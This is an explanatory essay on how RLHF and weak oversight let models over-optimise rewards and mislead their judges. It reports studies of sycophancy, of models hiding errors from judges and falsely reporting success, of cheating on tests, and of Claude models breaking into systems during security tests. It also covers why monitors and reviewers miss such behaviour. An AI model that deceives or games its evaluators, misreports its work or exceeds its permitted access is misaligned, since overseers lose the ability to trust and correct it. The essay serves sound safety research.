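Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for text with extreme scores found only small gains. These results are reassuring about those two models, but both are small by current standards. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and their favourable result for light tails depends on that assumption.

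### Over-optimisation

Training often raises quality at first and later lowers it while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the one it scored higher in each pair. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised outputs against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

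They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far a model's outputs have shifted from those of the original model. Let *d* be its square root. When the developer simply generates *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-*n* sampling), the true gain is

gain = *d* × (α − γ*d*)

where α and γ depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at *d* = α / 2γ and has vanished at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found that *d* × (α − γ log *d*) fits better.

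The selection effect from the example with 100 answers can explain why the true gain is smaller than the reward suggests, but it can't explain a decline if the errors are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs that differ from anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

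The labels in this experiment were right by definition, so the decline happened entirely because the smaller models failed to predict them. Gao and colleagues note that real judges add a second source of over-optimisation, because they sometimes choose an output that only appears to be what they want. Their setup leaves this out. With real judges, a curve like theirs would show how good the outputs seem to people, and actual quality could peak earlier.

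Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms' results, with GPT-4's verdicts as a substitute for the ground truth. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

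Developers can slow the decline by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the training into *k* rounds adds γ × *d* × log(*k*) to the final quality. The returns diminish, because each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing returns. New comparisons correct only the reward model's mistakes about the judges, not a bias that the judges share.

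Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model the quality of answers follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain can be at most

σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The reasoning is close to the example with 100 answers. *M* comparisons provide information about at most 2*M* answers, and the expected best of *m* draws from a normal curve is at most √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above the average. Even if every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 38%. A developer should also let *K* grow no faster than the logarithm of *M*, since further optimisation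 brings no gain and risks a decline.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The best achievable gain rose closely in line with √(log *M*), and only a little less closely when they added random error that reversed a third of the labels. Random errors by judges therefore seem to slow progress without changing its direction. The researchers haven't tested the prediction with human judges or with systematic errors.

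### From a slight preference to a habit

Systematic error is worse because training exaggerates it. If reinforcement learning finds the best trade-off between the reward and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the new probability of each output is proportional to

original probability × exp(λ × reward)

where λ is larger the weaker the penalty. Consider again the invented pair of answers in which B is worse but longer. The judges choose B 57% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.3 higher. If the original model writes A and B equally often, the trained model writes B this often:

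| λ | Share of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

The judges favoured the better answer in 43% of their judgements. At λ = 1, the model writes the better answer equally often, but with stronger optimisation it almost always writes the worse one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses this effect for replies that agree with the user. To a first approximation, such replies become more common if their average reward is higher than that of the original model's other replies. In the paper's computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration. The proposed remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop it from increasing. This doesn't remove the original model's sycophancy, and the developer has to know in advance which bias to penalise.

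Training can amplify a bias even when the judges do not have it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a model to use the word "AI" in its better replies but not in its worse ones, mainly when the prompt contained the phrase "can you". They then had GPT-4.1 rank the replies by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. But because the better replies contained the word, it appeared only in the preferred reply in 41% of the training pairs, and only in the rejected reply in 0.1%. When people judged replies under the same instructions, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

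A choice doesn't record the reason for it, so the reward model learned to give higher scores for the word "AI" as well as for quality. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of replies containing the word from 19% to 100%. In further tests with best-of-*n* sampling, the same process amplified sexist claims, advertising for particular brands and statements favouring the model's own preservation. The effect disappeared when the biased replies were no better than the others.

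Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Four independent reward models that penalized the word still selected replies containing it, because those were the best replies available. Retraining the reward model over five rounds eventually suppressed the bias, but quality then improved more slowly.

Hahm and colleagues planted these biases, and they leave open whether the same thing happens in ordinary training. Their most relevant test used two ordinary models with no planted bias. After training on the skewed comparisons, the share of replies with the word rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. The effect is much smaller, but careful judges would not have prevented it.

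### Answers that mislead the judge

None of these experiments measured whether people become worse at judging a model after it is trained. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this on two tasks with known answers. They presented their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The judges were 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork, all native English speakers, and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students by their own account. They had three minutes and could consult the passage, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read in full. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic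 engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

The researchers compared each model's outputs before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without telling the judges which were which. For the passages they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on earlier human verdicts on such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Judges typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts almost as well as two judges' verdicts did with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

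| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in judges' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct answers in any of the three settings, but judges approved more outputs and accepted wrong ones far more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false positive rate rose by 24 percentage points in each of the two passage settings and by 18 for programs. A higher false positive rate can also mean that judges have become more willing to approve any output, rather than less able to tell right from wrong. With the task-specific reward, the judges' final error rate was above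 50%, worse than random guessing.

The outputs had changed, but the judges were no less careful. They used the full three minutes for the passages in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them. Before training, the model's arguments for a wrong answer were often inconsistent or irrelevant. Afterwards they were coherent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the judge wrote. In one such case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's own tests, while the original model's program passed 58% but failed the judge's first test.

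As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often.

### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to extend this work and found serious problems in its code. During training, the code cut off each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, they found that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, with no part of the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but not correct answers. When they reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about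 98% of the time.

They then corrected these faults and repeated the training with the general reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. With the whole story available, the model could earn a higher reward by answering correctly.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limits were intentional, because people who evaluate outputs in practice also have limited information. The first author added that the judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention the restriction. The omission matters because the paper presented its training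 as standard practice, and few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about text that it cannot see.

The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, and not the one that produced the original paper's headline figure of 24.1 points. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Contrary to their summary, the faults alone therefore cannot explain the decline in the original experiment. For programs, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not repeat the training.

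Most importantly, they did not repeat the human study with the corrected model. That model is still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing its wrong answers are. This matters because a model's wrong answers can become more persuasive even as the model becomes more accurate.

The original human measurements still stand. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. This is striking for the passages, because the judges could look at the story and the reward model could not. Arguments that earned a high reward by sounding plausible also persuaded people who could check them. The experiment shows that training can produce misleading outputs when the reward depends on plausibility and the model cannot find correct answers. It gives little evidence of how often this happens in a well-built training process. The faulty conditions are unrealistic for questions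 about a short story, but they may resemble the conditions for a research question that neither the model nor the judge can settle.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

The problem reached a widely used product when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

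In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May, it explained in more detail that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons.

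Paid judges typically compare two replies to somebody else's question and follow written guidelines. By contrast, a user who presses a feedback button is reacting to one reply in their own conversation, without instructions and usually without another reply to compare it with. This feedback comes only from users who care enough to press the button. Both users and paid judges may like agreement, but any flattery in the reply is directed at the user.

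The GPT-4o episode is good evidence about optimising for user feedback but weak evidence about optimising for the judgements of paid annotators. Chandna and colleagues accept that the former has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they consider it importantly different from the latter. The episode does not show that paid judges kept the model honest before user feedback influenced it, because OpenAI does not say what its primary reward consisted of. It lists correctness, safety and compliance with its own specification among the things it tries to reward, and some of these may not come from human judges.

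The tests before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. OpenAI gave the updated model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will also prefer a flattering model in such a trial, so the trial cannot detect the error. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it chose to follow the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

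### Overselling work that is hard to check

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a subtler problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks whose results are hard to check, the models often left parts undone, played down problems and reported success. They did this much less on ordinary programming.

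In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks at the same time. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not. In another case, a model displayed a neatly formatted sample from a dataset it had built but did not mention that the questions gave away part of the answer. It identified the flaw as soon as Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues.

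He also had other AI models review the work. Their reviews were reasonably accurate in simple cases, but they sometimes accepted a confident report that a failed attempt had succeeded. Their assessments could be poor guides to actual progress, partly because the runs that involved cheating looked better despite achieving less. A developer who picks the best-looking of several runs will therefore tend to pick one that involved cheating, as in the example of the 100 answers.

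Greenblatt's main explanation is that developers grade hard-to-check tasks poorly during training and so reward outputs that merely look successful. This fits the pattern he describes, but he cannot observe Anthropic's training, and the graders may be AI models as well as people. He acknowledges that some of the failures may reflect limited ability instead. His evidence comes mostly from his own work, which often pushes the models to their limits, rather than from a controlled comparison. Anthropic has released newer models since.

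On tasks like his own, he put the chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and the chance that it would almost disappear at about 45%. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can check the result, and checking may be nearly as hard as doing the work.

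## Judging work that the judge cannot fully check

When Opus 4.5 reported a conversion it had not finished, Greenblatt could read the code and ask the model a direct question about it. Many judges are in a worse position. Some see only part of what an AI system did, such as its final report. Others could read every line and still not know whether the work is right.

### What the judge does not see

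Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to judges with incomplete information. An AI system goes through a sequence of states *s*, which has a true value G(*s*). The judge sees only some observations *o*, such as a log file, and forms a belief B about which sequence produced them. The judge then values the observations at the average over the possible sequences, weighted by how likely they seem:

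apparent value of *o* = sum over *s* of B(*s* given *o*) × G(*s*)

Judges choose between outputs by the usual formula, but with apparent values in place of true ones. If the same events always produce the same observations, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns the apparent value, and training the AI on that reward model maximises apparent value.

In the paper's main example, a model has to install software, and the judge sees only the log. The model can install it normally, so that an error message appears if something goes wrong. It can also add a command that hides error messages, or skip the installation. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that a success is worth 6, no attempt 0, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −4, because the user discovers it later. When the log contains nothing about the software, the judge thinks there is a 25% chance that the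 model hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried. The judge therefore values such a log at 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1, which is better than the −2 for a visible failure.

| What the model does | True value, on average | Apparent value, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 2.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

Training on this judge's choices teaches the model to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the model earns a higher reward by making the judge overestimate its work, whether or not it intends to deceive. The judge's 25% estimate may have been accurate before training, when the model rarely hid anything, but after training every empty log conceals a failure. The problem would disappear if the judge knew exactly how the trained model behaves and reasoned perfectly, but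 the researchers consider that unrealistic.

A suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem. Suppose another installation always succeeds and is worth 6 points to the user, but leaves no trace in the log unless the model asks for a detailed one. Reading the detailed log wastes the user's time, which takes away 1 point. If the judge thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, the judge will value the installation at 3 without the detailed log and 5 with it. Training therefore favours the detailed log, although the user would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

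They prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training settles on behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse. The reason is simple:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the apparent value goes up while the true value goes down, the judge must be overestimating more or underestimating less.

A developer who knew what the judge believed could correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated judges in four versions of the installation tasks. The correction produced the best behaviour in three of them, where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the judge's choices did not contain enough information, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the model was hiding errors. No comparison can therefore reveal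 how much the judge would mind the hiding. With real judges, the developer would also have to know what each assumes about events they did not see. It may be more practical to pay for a full inspection of some outputs, or to let judges question the model, which works only if the model answers truthfully.

A judge who reads only the write-up of a research project also sees only part of the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique. After an adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen. Claude Fable 5 achieved almost nothing. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If runs vary randomly by about 1 point,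 the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method does nothing. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made familiar methods sound new.

The researchers could see this because they had the transcripts, which are full records of the models' work and reasoning. A judge with only the write-ups would have overrated both projects. Owen and Bye cannot tell how much of the behaviour was cheating and how much was confusion, and their test does not show that training on human approval caused it.

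Transcripts help only if somebody can read them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which came to light while staff were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other case as serious. Reading the flagged transcripts alone would take one person about 77 working years at one minute each, so people have to rely on the automated search to find the ones they need to read.

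### When to trust an expert's intuition

Even judges who see everything must interpret it, and experts often do so by intuition. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses whose quick judgements were often right, while Daniel Kahneman had long documented people's systematic errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for visible cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

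Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions when they look for infections, because the early signs recur and the nurses soon learn whether a baby was ill. People who pick shares get plenty of feedback, but share prices are so hard to predict that they can learn little from it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true. He would have felt very sure of himself, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy.

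A maintainer who reviews code meets the conditions fairly well. Projects have stable conventions, the same kinds of bug recur, and a bad patch often causes a failed build or a complaint within days. The maintainer's intuitions about design are probably less reliable, since a poor design may not cause trouble for years.

Someone who decides whether a new AI model is safe to release has much less to learn from. Each generation of models differs from the last, so a warning sign in one may mean nothing in the next. Feedback is also poor. If they judge a model safe and nothing goes wrong for six months, the model may be safe, or it may not yet have had a chance to do harm. Years of making such decisions can make a person more confident without making them more accurate.

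Peer review of research is more like the safety decision than like code review, because reviewers seldom find out whether they were right. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review.

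Experience with human work may also mislead a judge of AI work. Reviewers may have learned that a clear, well-organised paper usually comes from a careful author. That cue is useful when people write the papers, but a model can write clearly about an experiment it ran badly. Training on human approval can make such cues even less reliable.

### Why alignment research is hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In this plan, AI agents gather evidence about whether the next, more capable model is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the evidence is reassuring, developers release that model, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail badly even if no agent tries to sabotage it, because people may accept a safety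 assessment that contains errors they cannot detect.

Much of the work is hard to supervise because people make systematic errors when they judge it. Researchers cannot give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests or patterns in its internal activity, and judge how much these reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. They also have to combine many uncertain results into one probability and decide which lines of research deserve more effort.

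Experts have been wrong before, as physicists were about the aether, but other experiments eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually progresses this way. Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on it, because they might not discover a mistake until after a dangerous model has been released.

People make errors in alignment research too. The paper gives five reasons why the errors of AI agents may be harder to spot:

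- Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- Agents may make mistakes that a person would not make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested.
- Agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes as one another.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to review properly.
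- Some of their arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make errors harder to notice, although their training setup was faulty. Anthropic's millions of transcripts illustrate the problem of volume. That AI will make arguments nobody can follow is a prediction about more capable systems. Unfamiliar mistakes could be hard or easy to catch, since some, like the file name, are obvious once somebody looks. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts, but they concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

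### Ten papers that share a flaw

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming. Suppose each paper favours safety by 2 to 1, meaning that its result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, these ratios multiply, and the ten papers favour safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. If all ten repeat a single finding in different words, they favour safety by only 2 to 1.

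Most bodies of research fall in between. Suppose a safe model always gets a favourable result, but there is a 10% chance that the method used in all ten papers cannot detect scheming. A scheming model then has at least a 10% chance of getting ten favourable results. Each paper alone can still be worth 2 to 1, but the ten together are worth just under 10 to 1. Even a thousand such papers would be worth no more than 10 to 1, much as extra judges add little when they share a bias.

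| Relation between the ten papers | Combined odds of safety | Remaining chance of scheming, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 10% chance of a shared blind spot | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| All repeat one finding | 2 to 1 | 33% |

Studies help more if they would fail for different reasons. A reader can easily see that two papers used the same technique, but it is harder to notice that they rest on the same unstated assumption about how models behave, or that the same kind of agent made the same subtle mistake in both. The links between papers can also change. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once. Choosing a few key papers makes the results easier to combine, but then the assessment depends on the judgement of whoever chose them.

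Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had to combine evidence in this way. One of its main claims is that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. The report supports this with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, an examination of how the current models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four are largely independent. But if models can tell when they are being tested, the tests of current models and the good record of earlier ones could both be misleading. The report says the company may have underestimated this awareness of testing.

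Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report, though it said the evidence could still support the earlier rating. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument behind this rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because if their reason is right, the risk could stop being low as soon as models improve.

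The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. Outsiders had less evidence to examine in November, when METR published a study of how much AI speeds up research at the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements like these. She points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

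### Whether people can still check the important results

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he acknowledges that his colleagues made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite much effort. But he thinks developers need a model that is about as good at alignment research as people are, and don't need to align a superintelligence directly. He argues that alignment researchers can understand such a model's work because it is in their own field. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he gave the premise behind this view, which is that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research.

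A commenter on the post objected that automated research would contain correlated errors, and that nobody could check all the small, fuzzy decisions throughout it, from how to structure the code to what to plot. Leike agreed that correlated errors are a worry, but he expects that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can adjust their instructions to the agents when they see a shared error. He also thinks most of the small decisions matter little.

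Kirgis and colleagues provide some evidence that experts can judge such work. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written each paper then reviewed the agent's version as a conference submission. The agents handled all the engineering, but the reviewers confidently rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked data and unclear prose. One agent had tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals and concluded that none could work.

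These reviewers were unusually well qualified because they had spent months on the same questions. But they knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. More importantly, both papers were plainly bad. The study shows that experts can recognise poor research, but subtly wrong research would be a harder test. AI reviewers also rejected the drafts in all of about fifteen rounds of self-review. Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper for comparison, so they cannot say whether those reviewers could tell good from bad or simply rejected everything. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, the agents that wrote these papers did not hide weak results, and they gave up their more attractive claims when experiments failed.

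Errors from many small decisions add up to much more when they go in the same direction. If an analysis involves 100 choices that each move the result by 0.1 points, the total error is typically around 1 point when the directions are random, but 10 points when every choice favours the more reassuring answer. Agents trained on the approval of the same judges could well err in the same direction, and a reviewer who examines only the final result would see no single choice worth questioning.

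Leike also suggests letting agents try many ideas and having them replicate the most interesting findings many times. This would expose lucky results like those of the repeated training runs, but not a flawed assumption that all the replications share. His reply seems right for errors that an expert would recognise on sight. For other errors, it depends on people knowing which results need a closer look, and he calls better performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points.

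### Skill learned on checkable tasks

Developers might not need reliable human judgements of hard tasks if models could learn the necessary skills from other training. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the suggestion that reinforcement learning on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve performance on tasks that nobody can check. This is plausible up to a point. A model that has learned to find gaps in proofs may also be better at finding gaps in ordinary arguments. Models also write well, although no program can score the quality of writing.

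Bowkis and colleagues answer that skill at writing is no evidence that skill carries over from mathematics and code. Writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people recognise good writing, so models could have learned it directly from human feedback. Developers could instead train on a checkable task that closely resembles the one they care about. For example, a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict misleading results. Developers would also struggle to tell whether the skill had carried over, because they would have to evaluate the task they could not check.

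Models' skill seems to carry over only partly to tasks whose results people can judge. METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

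However, models are also getting better at work that needs judgement. When an Epoch AI researcher first tried to automate his own job, the models failed every task. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on a broader set of the organisation's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including newer versions of those two, reached the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

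These results cannot show why models improved, because developers train them on human feedback as well as on checkable tasks. To separate the effects of the two, a developer would have to train one model without human feedback on the kind of work in question and compare it with a model that received it. Specialists would also have to be able to judge the outputs, so Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that are easy for specialists to evaluate but hard for other people, with the specialists' verdicts as the ground truth.

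## How experiments measure the quality of judgement

To find out how often judges are right, an experimenter needs a ground truth that the judges lack. But in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell explain that the tasks that matter most have no source of truth apart from human judgement, because developers who had another source would train on it directly. They suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and moving gradually towards harder ones that involve values.

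Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong, so their agreement is not a reliable substitute for a known answer. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen experts predicted the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company tries out two versions of something, such as a web page, on different customers. The experts agreed far more often than chance would produce (kappa was 0.53), but they were right only 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, and their most confident predictions did no better. Their answers were so strongly correlated that the fifteen were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. The sample is small enough that their true accuracy could be as high as about 58%. Still, an experimenter who treated their consensus as the ground truth would have penalised anyone who predicted the results better.

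### Ways to know more than the judge

The simplest method is to hide information from the judge. In several experiments on AI debate, the models could read a story and the judge saw only their arguments about it. The experimenters know the answer, but the judge can't look it up. A strict time limit has a similar effect if the story is long. But these judges could understand the text if they read it, so one accurate quotation can settle the question. Judging a plan for a year of research is different because no quotation can show whether the plan is good.

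In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. They recruited non-experts, who were unlikely to know the answers. Before showing participants any arguments, the researchers asked which answer they believed and how confident they were. Without this step, an experimenter can't distinguish a judge who weighed the evidence well from one who already knew the answer.

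Recording judges' earlier beliefs also shows when guessing alone could raise their accuracy. The judges in the main debate experiment started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy could rise by almost 9 points if they dropped those beliefs and guessed at random, so a fair comparison needs a second group that starts equally low.

Experimenters can also plant errors themselves, so that they know where the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts in Taiwan rated teaching videos, first alone and then with scores from an AI grader, some of which the researchers had replaced with wrong ones. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores. The researcher who decided the correct scores had read the AI's comments, so those scores were not fully independent of the AI. The team therefore also compared the results with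 the experts' average from the first round, after dropping the highest and lowest ratings.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *EduPanel* left out cases where the experts disagreed or where spotting the error required outside knowledge, which are the cases where a judge most needs help. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions whose errors experts have checked and marked, includes some errors that models made naturally. None came from a model trained to evade detection, though the paper suggests adding such errors in future. Even experts who knew both the right answer and the flawed one did not always agree on where the error was.

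People can also play the AI's part, as Irving and Askell proposed when models could not yet argue in ordinary language. In their prototype, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. One argued for what it showed and the other lied. The judge saw only rectangles that the players drew and one pixel that each player revealed at the end. The honest player usually won in informal games, but perhaps because human liars give themselves away in ways that a model might not. For example, if the judge gives each player 15 seconds to list details of the picture, a human liar struggles to invent them fast enough. Irving and Askell call such clues "tells", and showing the judge a finished transcript removes some of them.

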